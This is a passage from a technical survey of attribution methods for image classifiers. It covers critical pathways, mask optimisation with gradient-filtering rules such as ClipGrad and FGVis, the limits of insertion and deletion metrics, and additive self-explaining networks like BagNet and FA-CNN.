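$$\min_m \; \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert m \rVert_0 \le \kappa$$

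Earlier researchers had used this objective to find "critical pathways", small subnetworks that connect the image to the class score. One group reported that VGG-16 kept its prediction with about 87% of its units removed. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a subnetwork may reflect little of how the full network processed the image, because pruning can activate units that were previously inactive.

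In a small example network, two units output a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1. They feed two more units, u = ReLU(2a₁ − 3a₂) and v = ReLU(2a₂), and the class score is u + v.

| Network | u | v | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Without a₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Without a₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the full network, a₂ produces the whole score through v, and a₁ contributes nothing because u is off. Removing a₂ also removes the negative input to u, so u switches on and a₁ produces the same score through it. The two subnetworks have the same value under the pruning objective, although one uses only units that contributed nothing to the original score.

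To test an extreme case, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that repeatedly removes the active unit with the smallest estimated effect and never removes an inactive one. Each removal can cause inactive units to become active. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the units it kept had been inactive on the original image.

Khakzar and colleagues designed that algorithm to fail, so its figure shows what the objective permits, not what happens in practice. They also tested distillation guided routing, the method behind the 87% figure, which multiplies each unit's output by an adjustable number. When these numbers started at 1, about 8% of the selected units had originally been inactive. With random starting values, the selection drifted much further from the active units. They think the original work's subnetworks looked meaningful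 because it used a starting value of 1, a choice it didn't discuss.

### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank the units by how much they contribute to the class score in the full network. One version estimates the effect of removing a unit as |aⱼ · ∂Φ/∂aⱼ|, the absolute value of its output times the gradient. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the units, with zero as the baseline. Both give inactive units a contribution of zero, so neither can select them. A zero baseline is easier to justify for units than for pixels, because a unit that outputs zero has usually not detected its feature, whereas a black pixel may be part of the object.

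They checked what the subnetworks respond to by generating images that maximise the class score when only the selected units are available. For a photograph of figs, the images from subnetworks selected by contribution still contained figs after 98% of the units were removed. Images from the subnetworks selected by pruning looked like noise, except those from distillation guided routing with a starting value of 1.

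They then made an attribution map from the selected units by freezing every other unit at its value for the original image and computing the gradient of the class score, which they call the pathway gradient. Freezing the units does not change the class score for that image but blocks the gradient through them, so this step restricts only the backward pass. Guided backpropagation does too, but it does not choose the routes by their effect on the class score, as this method does. The version that uses |aⱼ · ∂Φ/∂aⱼ| ignores the sign, so it also keeps units that are strong evidence against the class.

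Khakzar and colleagues proved that the network with frozen units is linear in some ball around the image, within which no ReLU switches on or off. If unit j receives the input zⱼ, the distance from the image to the point where it would switch is

$$\frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert_2}$$

All the selected units are on, so this distance is greater than zero for each of them, and the frozen units cannot switch. The gradient is therefore constant in a ball around the input whose radius is the smallest of these distances. The result is modest because the proof gives no minimum size for the ball. It also doesn't show that the selected units can produce the class on their own, since the frozen units still pass on their original values.

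To test the maps, Khakzar and colleagues used remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from a whole dataset, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. They also removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured how much the original network's output changed. The table gives the area under each curve, and lower is better:

| Method | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap | Lowest-ranked first, ImageNet |
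|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, estimated removal | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, Integrated Gradients on units | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The pathway gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM and produced much more detailed maps, which changed when the researchers randomised the weights of a ResNet-50. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that it is better to measure contributions for units than for pixels, because a unit responds to a group of related pixels. But the pathway gradient differs from Integrated Gradients on pixels in two ways, since it uses the contributions of units and is a gradient rather than a share of the score. Comparing it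 with the plain gradient better isolates the effect of selecting units, which was large.

Retraining tests consistency indirectly. It shows whether the removed pixels held information that a new network needed, but the original network may have relied on other information.

### A sufficient route and the route used

If a restricted network still gives the answer, its remaining features are sufficient for that answer, but the full network may have used other features or given a different answer. Schulz and colleagues' ResNet-50 labelled 76.0% of test images correctly without a bottleneck and 98.4% with the per-image bottleneck at β = 10/k. For at least 22% of the images, the optimiser therefore found features that were sufficient for a label the full network did not give.

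This is possible because the optimiser is given the correct label and can remove the evidence for other classes. The trained version is not given the label for a new image, and its accuracy at the same β was 66.0%. Hong and colleagues report the same effect. With their bottleneck, ViT-B gave the correct label for 98.8% of the images that the full network had classified correctly and for 88.8% of those it had misclassified.

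A user can optimise the mask for the class that the network predicted, which ensures that the map concerns that prediction. But the optimiser can still remove evidence against the class, and the map will not show that the full network had to outweigh that evidence.

A similar problem affects image-text models. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, describe "forced explanations", in which the bottleneck highlights part of an image even though nothing in it matches the text. They say this happens because the objective treats every image-text pair as equally reliable. Their version estimates how uncertain the match is for each pair and gives less weight to fitting the text when the uncertainty is high. In their examples, this suppressed the attribution for completely mismatched pairs.

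*ConceptFlow* (2025) traces connections between human-recognisable concepts in convolutional networks. Pruning a small share of these connections reduced accuracy only slightly, because many had backups that carried similar information, but pruning more made accuracy drop steeply. Even when the full network classifies correctly, a connection can therefore be active but unnecessary, and an optimiser that looks for the smallest sufficient set will leave it out.

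Ranking units by their contribution in the full network avoids routes that pruning creates, but it can miss redundant ones. In the earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂), ranking by the estimated effect of removal would select neither input, while ranking by Integrated Gradients would credit both. Units selected by contribution also need a separate check that they are sufficient.

Later work on pathways has not settled on one of these aims. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods for keeping the same share of units for every image and selecting very different units for images of the same class. They train a second network to predict which units to keep, penalising it for changing the output and for keeping too many units. The resulting selections are more alike within a class and can be transferred to other images of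 that class. But the objective again rewards preserving the output, so the selections can include units that were inactive in the full network. Similar selections within a class are also not necessarily more accurate, since a network may recognise one dog by its head and another by its legs.

Training can bring the two routes closer together. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) starts from the premise that an attribution method can reveal only the evidence a classifier has learned to use. It leaves the network's design unchanged but adds a bottleneck to the training objective, which discourages the classifier from responding to changes in the background. The resulting map describes a different classifier from the one ordinary training would have produced. Other designs go further and train a selector together with the classifier, so that the restricted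 network is the only one in use. The gap remains for a network that is already trained, and a mask on the pixels can exploit it much as pruning does.

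## Masks optimised to raise the class score

In Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, an optimiser searches for a small part of the image that keeps the class score high. The pixels it finds may do so through units the network did not use for the original photograph. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, built an optimiser that often finds such pixels, and then restricted it. The results below come from the 2026 revision of their paper, titled *Beyond Output Faithfulness*.

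### Five nested masks

A mask α gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The network then classifies a blend of the image x and a reference R, such as a plain grey picture:

$$\tilde x = \alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel with a mask value of 1 stays unchanged, and one with a value of 0 takes the colour of the reference. Earlier methods optimised a single mask. The class score alone does little to favour removing pixels, so these methods also limited the mask's area, and the map depended on the limit the user chose. The insertion score, however, depends on a sequence of images, from empty to complete.

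Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), Zhang and Mcmillan's method, approximates this sequence with five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. For the mask that should keep a share a of the N pixels, the optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -s(\tilde x) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - aN\Big|$$

The first term rewards a high class score s, and the second penalises a mask of the wrong size. The optimiser starts with the smallest mask. Each later mask is the previous one plus a non-negative amount, so a pixel in the 10% mask also belongs to the four larger ones. The attribution map is the sum of the five masks. The optimiser picks a new random colour for R at each of its 100 steps per mask, to keep the masks from depending on one background.

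### How a mask can change the pathway

A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows what can go wrong. Let

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = u + 3v$$

Both pixels equal 1 in the original image, and the reference is 0.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | u | v | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only x₁ kept, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
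| Only x₂ kept, (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original score comes entirely from u, which needs both pixels and treats them alike. Removing x₂ switches u off and v on, which triples the score. If we compute insertion with the class score instead of the probability, a map that ranks x₁ first gets 2, the average of 3 and 1, while the opposite ranking gets 1/2. The insertion test therefore strongly favours x₁, although the original computation does not.

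Zhang and Mcmillan call this pathway rerouting. Critical pathways found by pruning can also include units that were off in the full network, but here the altered image switches those units on and the network stays intact. A mask on a real photograph can change the input in far more ways than in this example, because it can dim tens of thousands of pixels by different amounts, and the dimming creates new edges and textures.

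### Measuring the rerouting

To find out whether a high insertion score depends on the features behind the original prediction, Zhang and Mcmillan first identify those features. They take the last block of convolutional layers and set one feature map (or "channel") to zero at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the class probability most. They stop when the probability for the complete photograph has fallen to half its original value or less. Then they repeat the insertion test with those feature maps still at zero and compute

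$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the selected feature maps at zero}}{\text{insertion score of the intact network}}$$

A high ρ means that most of the insertion score remains after removing the features that produced the original prediction. In the two-pixel example, the selected unit is u. With u set to zero, the map that ranks x₁ first scores 3 after the first pixel is inserted and 0 after the second, an average of 1.5, so ρ is 1.5/2 = 0.75. For the opposite ranking, ρ is 0.

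On ImageNet with a ResNet50, unrestricted EQO had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. Its ρ was 0.822, compared with 0.433. The procedure at least halves the probability for the complete photograph, so a ρ somewhat below 0.5 is unsurprising for a method whose partly restored images rely on the same features, but 0.822 is hard to explain that way. When Zhang and Mcmillan instead removed the same number of feature maps at random from a VGG16, ρ was close to 1 for every method, so the number of missing feature maps does not explain the drop.

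The result also held when they repeated the test on three layers of VGG16, with three stopping thresholds for each. For unrestricted EQO, ρ stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 and was well above that of every other method in all nine combinations.

A second check compares the activations in the last block for the partly restored images with those for the original photograph. On ResNet50, the mean squared difference was 1.494 for unrestricted EQO and 0.505 for Grad-CAM. Cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the activations, gives a less clear result, because Integrated Gradients was further from the original than EQO, at 0.485 compared with 0.592. But the partly restored images for Integrated Gradients also had a very low class probability, whereas those for EQO got a high probability from unusual activations.

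The third check replaces the photograph with a black image. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* to test their method, FGVis. The optimiser adjusts the mask to raise the score of each ImageNet class in turn, except the class the network already predicts for the black image. Because the reference is grey, the mask can draw shapes by setting each pixel to a shade between black and grey. Unrestricted EQO made ResNet50 predict the target class in 97.1% of 999 trials. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the mask must have supplied it.

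This tests what the optimiser can do and does not show how much the network draws on an ordinary photograph. The high ρ is better evidence for that because it comes from photographs and the network's own predictions.

The maps also do poorly on an existing test, deletion. On ResNet50, unrestricted EQO had the worst deletion score of all the methods, at 0.207, and the next worst was 0.149. It also had the worst score on VGG16. On a dataset of bird photographs, it was worst with one network and tied for worst with the other. Removing the pixels that best build up a class score from an empty image is evidently not the best way to lower that score.

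### The ClipGrad rules

ClipGrad restricts the optimiser by filtering the gradient used to update the mask. For each unit in the convolutional layers, it compares the value h for the original image with the value h̃ for the masked image. It also uses γ, the gradient of the loss with respect to h̃. Because the optimiser lowers the loss, it would lower h̃ where γ is positive and raise it where γ is negative.

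The strict variant, value matching (VM), follows these steps:

1. Run the original image through the network and store h for every unit.
2. Run the masked image through the network to get h̃, and start the backward pass.
3. At each unit, set γ to zero if the optimiser would raise a value that is already above h.
4. Also set γ to zero if it would lower a value that is already at or below h.
5. Pass every other γ on unchanged, and use the signal that reaches the mask to update it.

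Two other variants each use half of VM. IVM applies only step 3, and AVM only step 4. The looser variant, inactivated binary matching (IBM), blocks increases in any unit that was off for the original image and does not constrain the others.

| Original value h | Masked value h̃ | The optimiser would | VM | IVM | AVM | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Raise it | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
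| 2 | 3 | Lower it | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| 2 | 1 | Lower it | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| 0 | 1 | Raise it | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

Zhang and Mcmillan derive VM from a second loss term that penalises the distance |h̃ − h|. They weight this distance by |γ|, on the reasoning that a unit matters more if the class score is more sensitive to it. With both loss terms, the gradient at the unit becomes

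$$\gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h)$$

If the original loss pushes the unit away from h, the two terms cancel. If it pushes the unit back towards h, they add up to 2γ, and the learning rate can absorb the factor of 2. The weighting therefore drops out, and the rule depends only on the direction of the push.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the mask has dimmed x₂ to 0.5. Both u and v are then 0.5, and the class score is 2. Raising x₂ would change the score at a rate of 1 through u and −3 through v, so the unrestricted optimiser dims x₂ further. VM and IBM both block the signal through v, which was 0 for the original image. Only the signal through u remains, so the optimiser brightens x₂ again.

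Like guided backpropagation, ClipGrad changes only the backward signal, but in mask optimisation that signal also determines which masked images the network receives. ClipGrad does not hold the units at their original values, because an update it allows for one unit also changes the pixels that other units depend on, and hiding part of a photograph changes the activations anyway.

### VM and IBM compared

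The table gives results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Lower values are better in every column except the insertion score, where higher is better.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ | Squared difference in activations | Black image driven to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 1.494 | 97.1% |
| IBM | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.415 | 0.1% |
| AVM | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.1% |
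| VM | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.1% |
| IVM | 0.561 | 0.135 | 0.417 | 0.435 | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.505 | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 | 0.817 | Not tested |

Loosening the restriction from VM to IBM raises both the insertion score and ρ by 0.036. Removing it raises the insertion score by another 0.223, but ρ by 0.364. Most of unrestricted EQO's advantage over Grad-CAM therefore disappears once the original activations constrain the optimiser, though both restricted variants keep a small lead. VM has a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM and a slightly lower ρ, so its lead does not come with more rerouting by this measure.

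IBM has a better deletion score than VM and almost the same difference in activations, so ρ is the main reason to prefer VM on this network. VM was also more stable. When Zhang and Mcmillan repeated the optimisation on VGG16 with different random background colours, the top 20% of pixels overlapped by 91% for VM and 84% for IBM. They recommend VM as the default and IBM for users who care more about the insertion score.

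The two variants also treat evidence against the class differently. As with the information bottleneck, the optimiser can raise the class score by hiding such evidence. VM blocks the signal that would lower a unit below its original value, but IBM lets it through, which may partly explain why IBM's insertion score is higher.

AVM shows why one check is not enough. On VGG16 its ρ was 0.424, almost the same as IBM's 0.423, but it made the network assign the black image to the target class in 95.2% of trials. AVM never prevents the optimiser from raising a unit, so the optimiser can still raise the class score by creating new activations. On ResNet50 the rate was only 0.1%. Zhang and Mcmillan suggest that skip connections limit the effect of a one-sided rule, but the rate was 20.7% on ConvNeXt, which also has skip connections.

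### The earlier FGVis rule

FGVis optimises a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel. Wagner and colleagues wanted very detailed maps, so they could not use the usual protection against artificial patterns, which is to make the mask smooth or coarse. They instead required that a masked image contain only features that the original image has in the same place. For a unit with a ReLU, this means

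$$0 \le \tilde h \le h$$

FGVis enforces this through the gradient. If a unit's value rises above h, FGVis blocks the unit's whole gradient signal, including any part that would bring the value back down. VM and IVM let that part through. Unlike VM, FGVis also allows the optimiser to lower a unit to zero, so in a ReLU network it is most similar to IVM.

In their main test, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that each network classified with a probability of at least 0.995, and optimised a mask for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The optimiser reached that class every time on all four networks without the rule, but on at most 0.2% of the photographs with it. Without the rule, one masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with probability 1. Zhang and Mcmillan put the FGVis rule into EQO and found that it also worked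 on black images, where the optimiser's success rate was 0.1%. They did not compare the two rules on insertion or ρ.

Wagner and colleagues also confirmed a pattern in their maps by changing the images. For a VGG16, the maps for "school bus" kept the yellow paint, while those for "minivan" kept mostly edges and often lost the colour. When they swapped the colour channels of correctly classified photographs, the network still classified 83% of the minivans correctly, but only 8% of the school buses. This is good evidence of consistency because the test doesn't use a mask.

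FGVis also had a much better deletion score than RISE on ResNet50 (0.064 compared with 0.108), in a version that searches for pixels whose removal lowers the class probability. Zhang and Mcmillan got a very poor deletion score of 0.489 on VGG16 when they optimised deletion under VM. A likely reason is that deleting evidence means lowering units below their original values, which VM blocks and FGVis allows.

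### Limits of the checks

Zhang and Mcmillan say that ρ can be used to rank methods but not to certify them. Every partly restored image changes the hidden activations to some extent, and no value of ρ marks the point at which a map stops explaining the original prediction. A low ρ is also not enough to certify a method. Integrated Gradients had the lowest ρ in the table, but its insertion score was already so low that the missing feature maps could reduce it only slightly.

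Setting feature maps to zero can also put the network into a state that no photograph would produce. Replacing them with their average values instead sometimes gave ratios above 1, apparently because an average value can be evidence for the class. The selection is greedy, so a different set of feature maps might support the same prediction.

VM's rule comes from a term that keeps activations close to their original values, which partly explains its good result in the activation comparison. That comparison is therefore not a fully independent test of VM.

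On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and Mcmillan hid the image patches that supported the prediction instead of removing feature maps. The ratio was 0.453 for unrestricted EQO and 0.397 for VM. But two other attribution methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had ratios of 0.467 and 0.462, so by this measure they would be slightly worse than EQO, which reroutes. The black-image test separated EQO from VM much more clearly, with rates of 99.5% and 0.1%.

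### The case for optimising the score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone should use a method that does not optimise the evaluation score if that score measures quality. The usual answer is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They tested this on a classifier of film reviews by searching for the ranking of words with the best combination of two scores similar to insertion and deletion. The search beat the best existing method, by 0.720 to 0.649, and did reasonably well on most other measures. When they disturbed the rankings, its advantage shrank only slightly faster than that of other methods, so they found at most slight overfitting to the model.

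This result may not carry over to images. The sentences averaged 19 words, and the search could only keep or delete whole words. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a soft mask can change each one by any amount.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if insertion and deletion measure a desirable property of image attribution maps, the principled way to produce a map is to optimise them directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels, using the hidden features of the unchanged classifier. For each training image, it draws several random numbers k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels for each, and adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the predicted class. Random noise in the ranking lets it try different selections. After training, producing a map takes about four milliseconds and needs no further optimisation.

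Møller and colleagues measure quality by the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM came first on three of four networks. On ResNet50 it scored 0.607 compared with 0.568 for RISE, but that lead was not statistically significant. On VGG16 it came fifth, scoring 0.395 compared with 0.532 for RISE. They think this is because Ra-NEM only predicts a ranking for a new image and cannot test and correct it.

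One objection to these scores is that they depend on how pixels are removed. To address this, Ra-NEM is trained with black, blurred and noisy replacements, and on ConvNeXt the three methods compared ranked in the same order with every replacement. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement heavily affects both the scores and the ranking of methods. Varying the replacement does not rule out rerouting either. Unrestricted EQO is trained with random colours, and on VGG16 its insertion score was higher than VM's with both a grey reference (0.682 vs 0.487) and a blurred one (0.888 vs 0.628).

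The theoretical argument for Ra-NEM relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the best set of n pixels is always part of the best set of n + 1. If this holds, a single ranking gives the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many models, but argue that any method that produces a single map assumes an order of this kind. Monotonicity does not prevent rerouting. The two-pixel example satisfies it, since the best pair contains the best single pixel, x₁, but the optimal ranking still gets its high score through v.

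Combining the insertion and deletion scores does not solve the problem either, because the maps with the most rerouting would still rank first. In Zhang and Mcmillan's results for ResNet50, the difference between the two scores is 0.642 for unrestricted EQO, 0.533 for IBM and 0.424 for Grad-CAM.

Møller and colleagues report further tests in Ra-NEM's favour. It was the least sensitive to small changes in the image, and its maps changed when they randomised the classifier's weights, though a rerouted mask could pass that test too. On ResNet50, removing the 17% of the image that Ra-NEM ranked highest was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE. Ra-NEM may well reroute less than EQO, because it keeps or removes whole pixels and has to learn one rule for thousands of images. Measuring ρ for its maps would test this directly.

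In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) had already trained a network to optimise these curves directly, although Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier method that did so. *Learn to Rank* also compares its method with an even earlier one, Metric-Driven Attributions. Schinagl and colleagues are more cautious about the objective, warning that optimising single pixels could exploit fine patterns that the classifier is vulnerable to. They therefore rank the cells of a grid during training and vary its size and position at random. On a vision transformer, their method had the best deletion score, 0.138, and an insertion score of 0.611, behind the best competitor's 0.638. Three optimisation steps on each new image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649. Schinagl and colleagues still call both scores proxies for explanation quality.

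A method could also optimise ρ, since anyone with access to the network can compute it. Zhou and Shah therefore distinguish such scores from tests that use information the attribution method does not have. They gave film reviews random labels, planted words that were the only way to predict those labels, and trained new classifiers on the reviews. Their search no longer led consistently. It found the most planted text in one of the six versions, tied for first in two, and fell behind in the other three.

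## Networks that sum a map to get the class score

Mask optimisers search for a map after the network has computed its class score, but some researchers build networks that produce a map first and then sum its entries to get the score. These networks need no separate attribution method, and their maps satisfy completeness by design.

Two properties determine whether the map also marks the right pixels. A network is additive if the class score is a simple sum or average over the map. It is local if each map entry depends only on a few pixels at the matching place in the image. Additivity alone is not enough. Suppose, for example, that the left half of an image holds 4 units of evidence for a class, the right half holds none, and the class score is the average of a map with two entries.

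| How the network fills the map | Map (left, right) | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry comes from its own half | (4, 0) | 2 |
| The entries are swapped | (0, 4) | 2 |
| Each entry averages both halves | (2, 2) | 2 |

All three networks agree on the score of each image, and every map averages to exactly that score. In each network, removing the left half of the image lowers the score from 2 to 0 and removing the right half changes nothing, but only the local network's map puts all the credit on the left. Because the score is the average of the map, the map shows how much each position in the last layer contributes. For it to also show which pixels matter, each position must depend only on the pixels near it.

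### BagNet

BagNet has both properties. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built it from a ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter combines the feature maps at a single location, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer then depends on a patch of q × q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33 depending on the version. This is equivalent to splitting the image into patches, as Brendel and Bethge explain on their code page, *bag of local features models*.

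The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, φ(xₚ), and multiplies them by the weights of a class, w, to get that patch's evidence. The class score is the average over all P patches:

$$s = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} w\cdot\varphi(x_p)$$

With 17×17-pixel patches, each covering 0.6% of a 224×224 image, BagNet ranked the correct ImageNet class among its top five for 80.5% of images, matching AlexNet, an early and influential convolutional network. With 33×33 patches, which cover 2% of the image, it reached 87.6%. The best classifiers of this kind before deep learning reached about 75%, and the unmasked VGG16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached 90.4%. BagNet processes 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50, because it shrinks its grids less.

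The patches that give BagNet the most evidence for a tench, a large fish, often show fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs are holding up the fish. BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of green pieces of cucumber whose edges look like an apple's. The class score is an average over patches, so these patches contributed to it directly.

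BagNet's heatmap does not show which of the 1,089 pixels in a 33×33 patch mattered, because BagNet is an ordinary non-linear network within each patch. The patches also overlap, so hiding one region changes the evidence from every patch that touches it.

### Relations that BagNet cannot represent

BagNet ignores the relative positions of its patches, so it cannot detect whether a frame connects a bicycle's wheels. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image containing only five unconnected wheels, which would have more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

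More precisely, let δ₁ and δ₂ be changes to two parts of the image that are more than q pixels apart. Their effects on the class score must add up:

$$s(x) - s(x+\delta_1+\delta_2) = \big[s(x)-s(x+\delta_1)\big] + \big[s(x)-s(x+\delta_2)\big]$$

If the pixels are far apart, this rules out both of the earlier two-pixel functions, min(1, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). For these functions, the effect of switching off both pixels is not the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone.

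The same limitation makes the map easier to interpret. In BagNet, removing one part of the image never changes how much a distant part contributes to the class score, so the effect of removing a region matches its share of the score. One number per patch is therefore enough to describe its contribution, which would not be true if that contribution depended on distant patches.

Brendel and Bethge tested how far ordinary networks behave in the same way. They masked patches that together covered about a quarter of the image, both one at a time and all at once, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so BagNet's restriction would remove more of what those networks compute.

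In another test, they masked the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that each map ranked highest. Masking the patches chosen by BagNet-17's heatmaps lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.263. DeepLIFT, the best of four attribution methods applied to the ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.379. This is good evidence that the two networks use similar parts of an image, but not that BagNet's heatmap explains the ResNet-50, because the heatmap contains no information about that network's weights.

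### Additive networks without small patches

Many ordinary networks are already additive. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove that a network with average pooling and a linear final layer computes each class score by averaging the scores for that class from every location. The proof only swaps the order of averaging and multiplying, as in the derivation of CAM. They conclude that such networks can count as self-explainable, with each class's weights serving as a prototype, or typical example, of the class. But they find that these weights are poor prototypes, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the features of images from their own class on three datasets.

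*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) applies the same reordering during training. It replaces the final layers of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 with 1×1 filters that produce one map per class, and averages each map to get the class score. This leaves the ResNet-50's function unchanged and, as expected, its accuracy on photographs of the retina stayed at 89.9%. The VGG-16 loses several fully connected layers, yet its accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.5%. The change lets training penalise the map directly, for example to push weak evidence towards zero.

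Berens then removed the highest-ranked patches from the images and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On retinal scans, Soft-CAM's ResNet-50 beat all five post-hoc methods. But on the retinal photographs, guided backpropagation did best and Integrated Gradients came second, even though Soft-CAM's map is the only one the network uses to compute its score. Soft-CAM's map has a grid of about 16×16 cells with large receptive fields, which Berens names as a limitation. A map that gives the exact contribution of each coarse cell can apparently be less accurate about which pixels matter than a finer, approximate map.

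### FA-CNN

FA-CNN goes further and removes the class weights from the final layer. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, assign a fixed group of R feature maps to each class. With 600 feature maps and 100 classes, each class has six. The pooling head averages the group over all N locations:

$$Y^c = \frac{1}{RN}\sum_{k \in c}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The proof that these feature maps contain the Grad-CAM map is short:

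1. The gradient of Yᶜ is the same positive constant at every location of the class's own feature maps, and zero in all others.
2. Grad-CAM therefore gives the R feature maps of the class equal weights and ignores the rest.
3. The feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, so their weighted sum is never negative and Grad-CAM's own ReLU changes nothing.
4. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the average of the R feature maps, apart from a constant factor that disappears when software rescales the map for display.

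So one forward pass gives the maps for all classes. But the proof applies to Yᶜ, the class's value before FA-CNN's last step, which divides it by the sum over all classes. If two classes have values of 3 and 1, the first gets a final score of 0.75. If the second class's value rises to 3, the first class's score falls to 0.5, but its map stays the same. Grad-CAM applied to the final score would subtract the evidence for the other class, so its map would no longer match FA-CNN's.

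The other new component is a damped skip connection, which limits how much each layer can change the feature maps. An ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which may be much larger than the input. In layer L, FA-CNN instead computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

F is the layer's filters, and tanh keeps their output between −1 and 1. Multiplying both sides by L shows that L·X_L differs from (L − 1)·X_{L−1} by at most 1. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this bound also holds after max pooling, so a user can see how the map for a class develops from layer to layer. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps highlighted the grass, and from layer 12 onwards they closely matched Grad-CAM.

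The bound does not ensure that the early maps resemble the final one. In a network with 24 layers, the last 12 can together undo everything the first 12 built. The bound also does not make the network local, because it limits how large a change can be, not which pixels can cause it.

The design loses little accuracy. Farvardin and Chapman trained FA-CNN with a minimal recipe, without momentum or weight decay, and compared it with ResNets trained with either that recipe or a standard one. The table gives accuracy in percent; ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

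| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN, pooling head | 93.1 | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| Same layers, ordinary skip connections and linear head | 93.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-18, minimal recipe | 93.6 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-50, minimal recipe | 91.5 | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-18, standard recipe | 94.9 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 94.5 | 78.1 | 83.0 |

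FA-CNN was one to two percentage points behind the best ResNet on each dataset. The paper does not report results for FA-CNN trained with the standard recipe, so the table does not show whether the design or the training explains the gap.

FA-CNN's maps did less well in a test that removes the pixels a map marks as irrelevant and measures how much accuracy remains. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, RISE and occlusion did better than FA-CNN and Grad-CAM. The methods were similar at 40 to 60%, and FA-CNN did better than occlusion beyond that. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that RISE and occlusion do better at first because they can identify evidence against the class, and removing it raises accuracy. FA-CNN's maps contain only positive values, so they cannot distinguish such evidence from empty background.

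### PiNets

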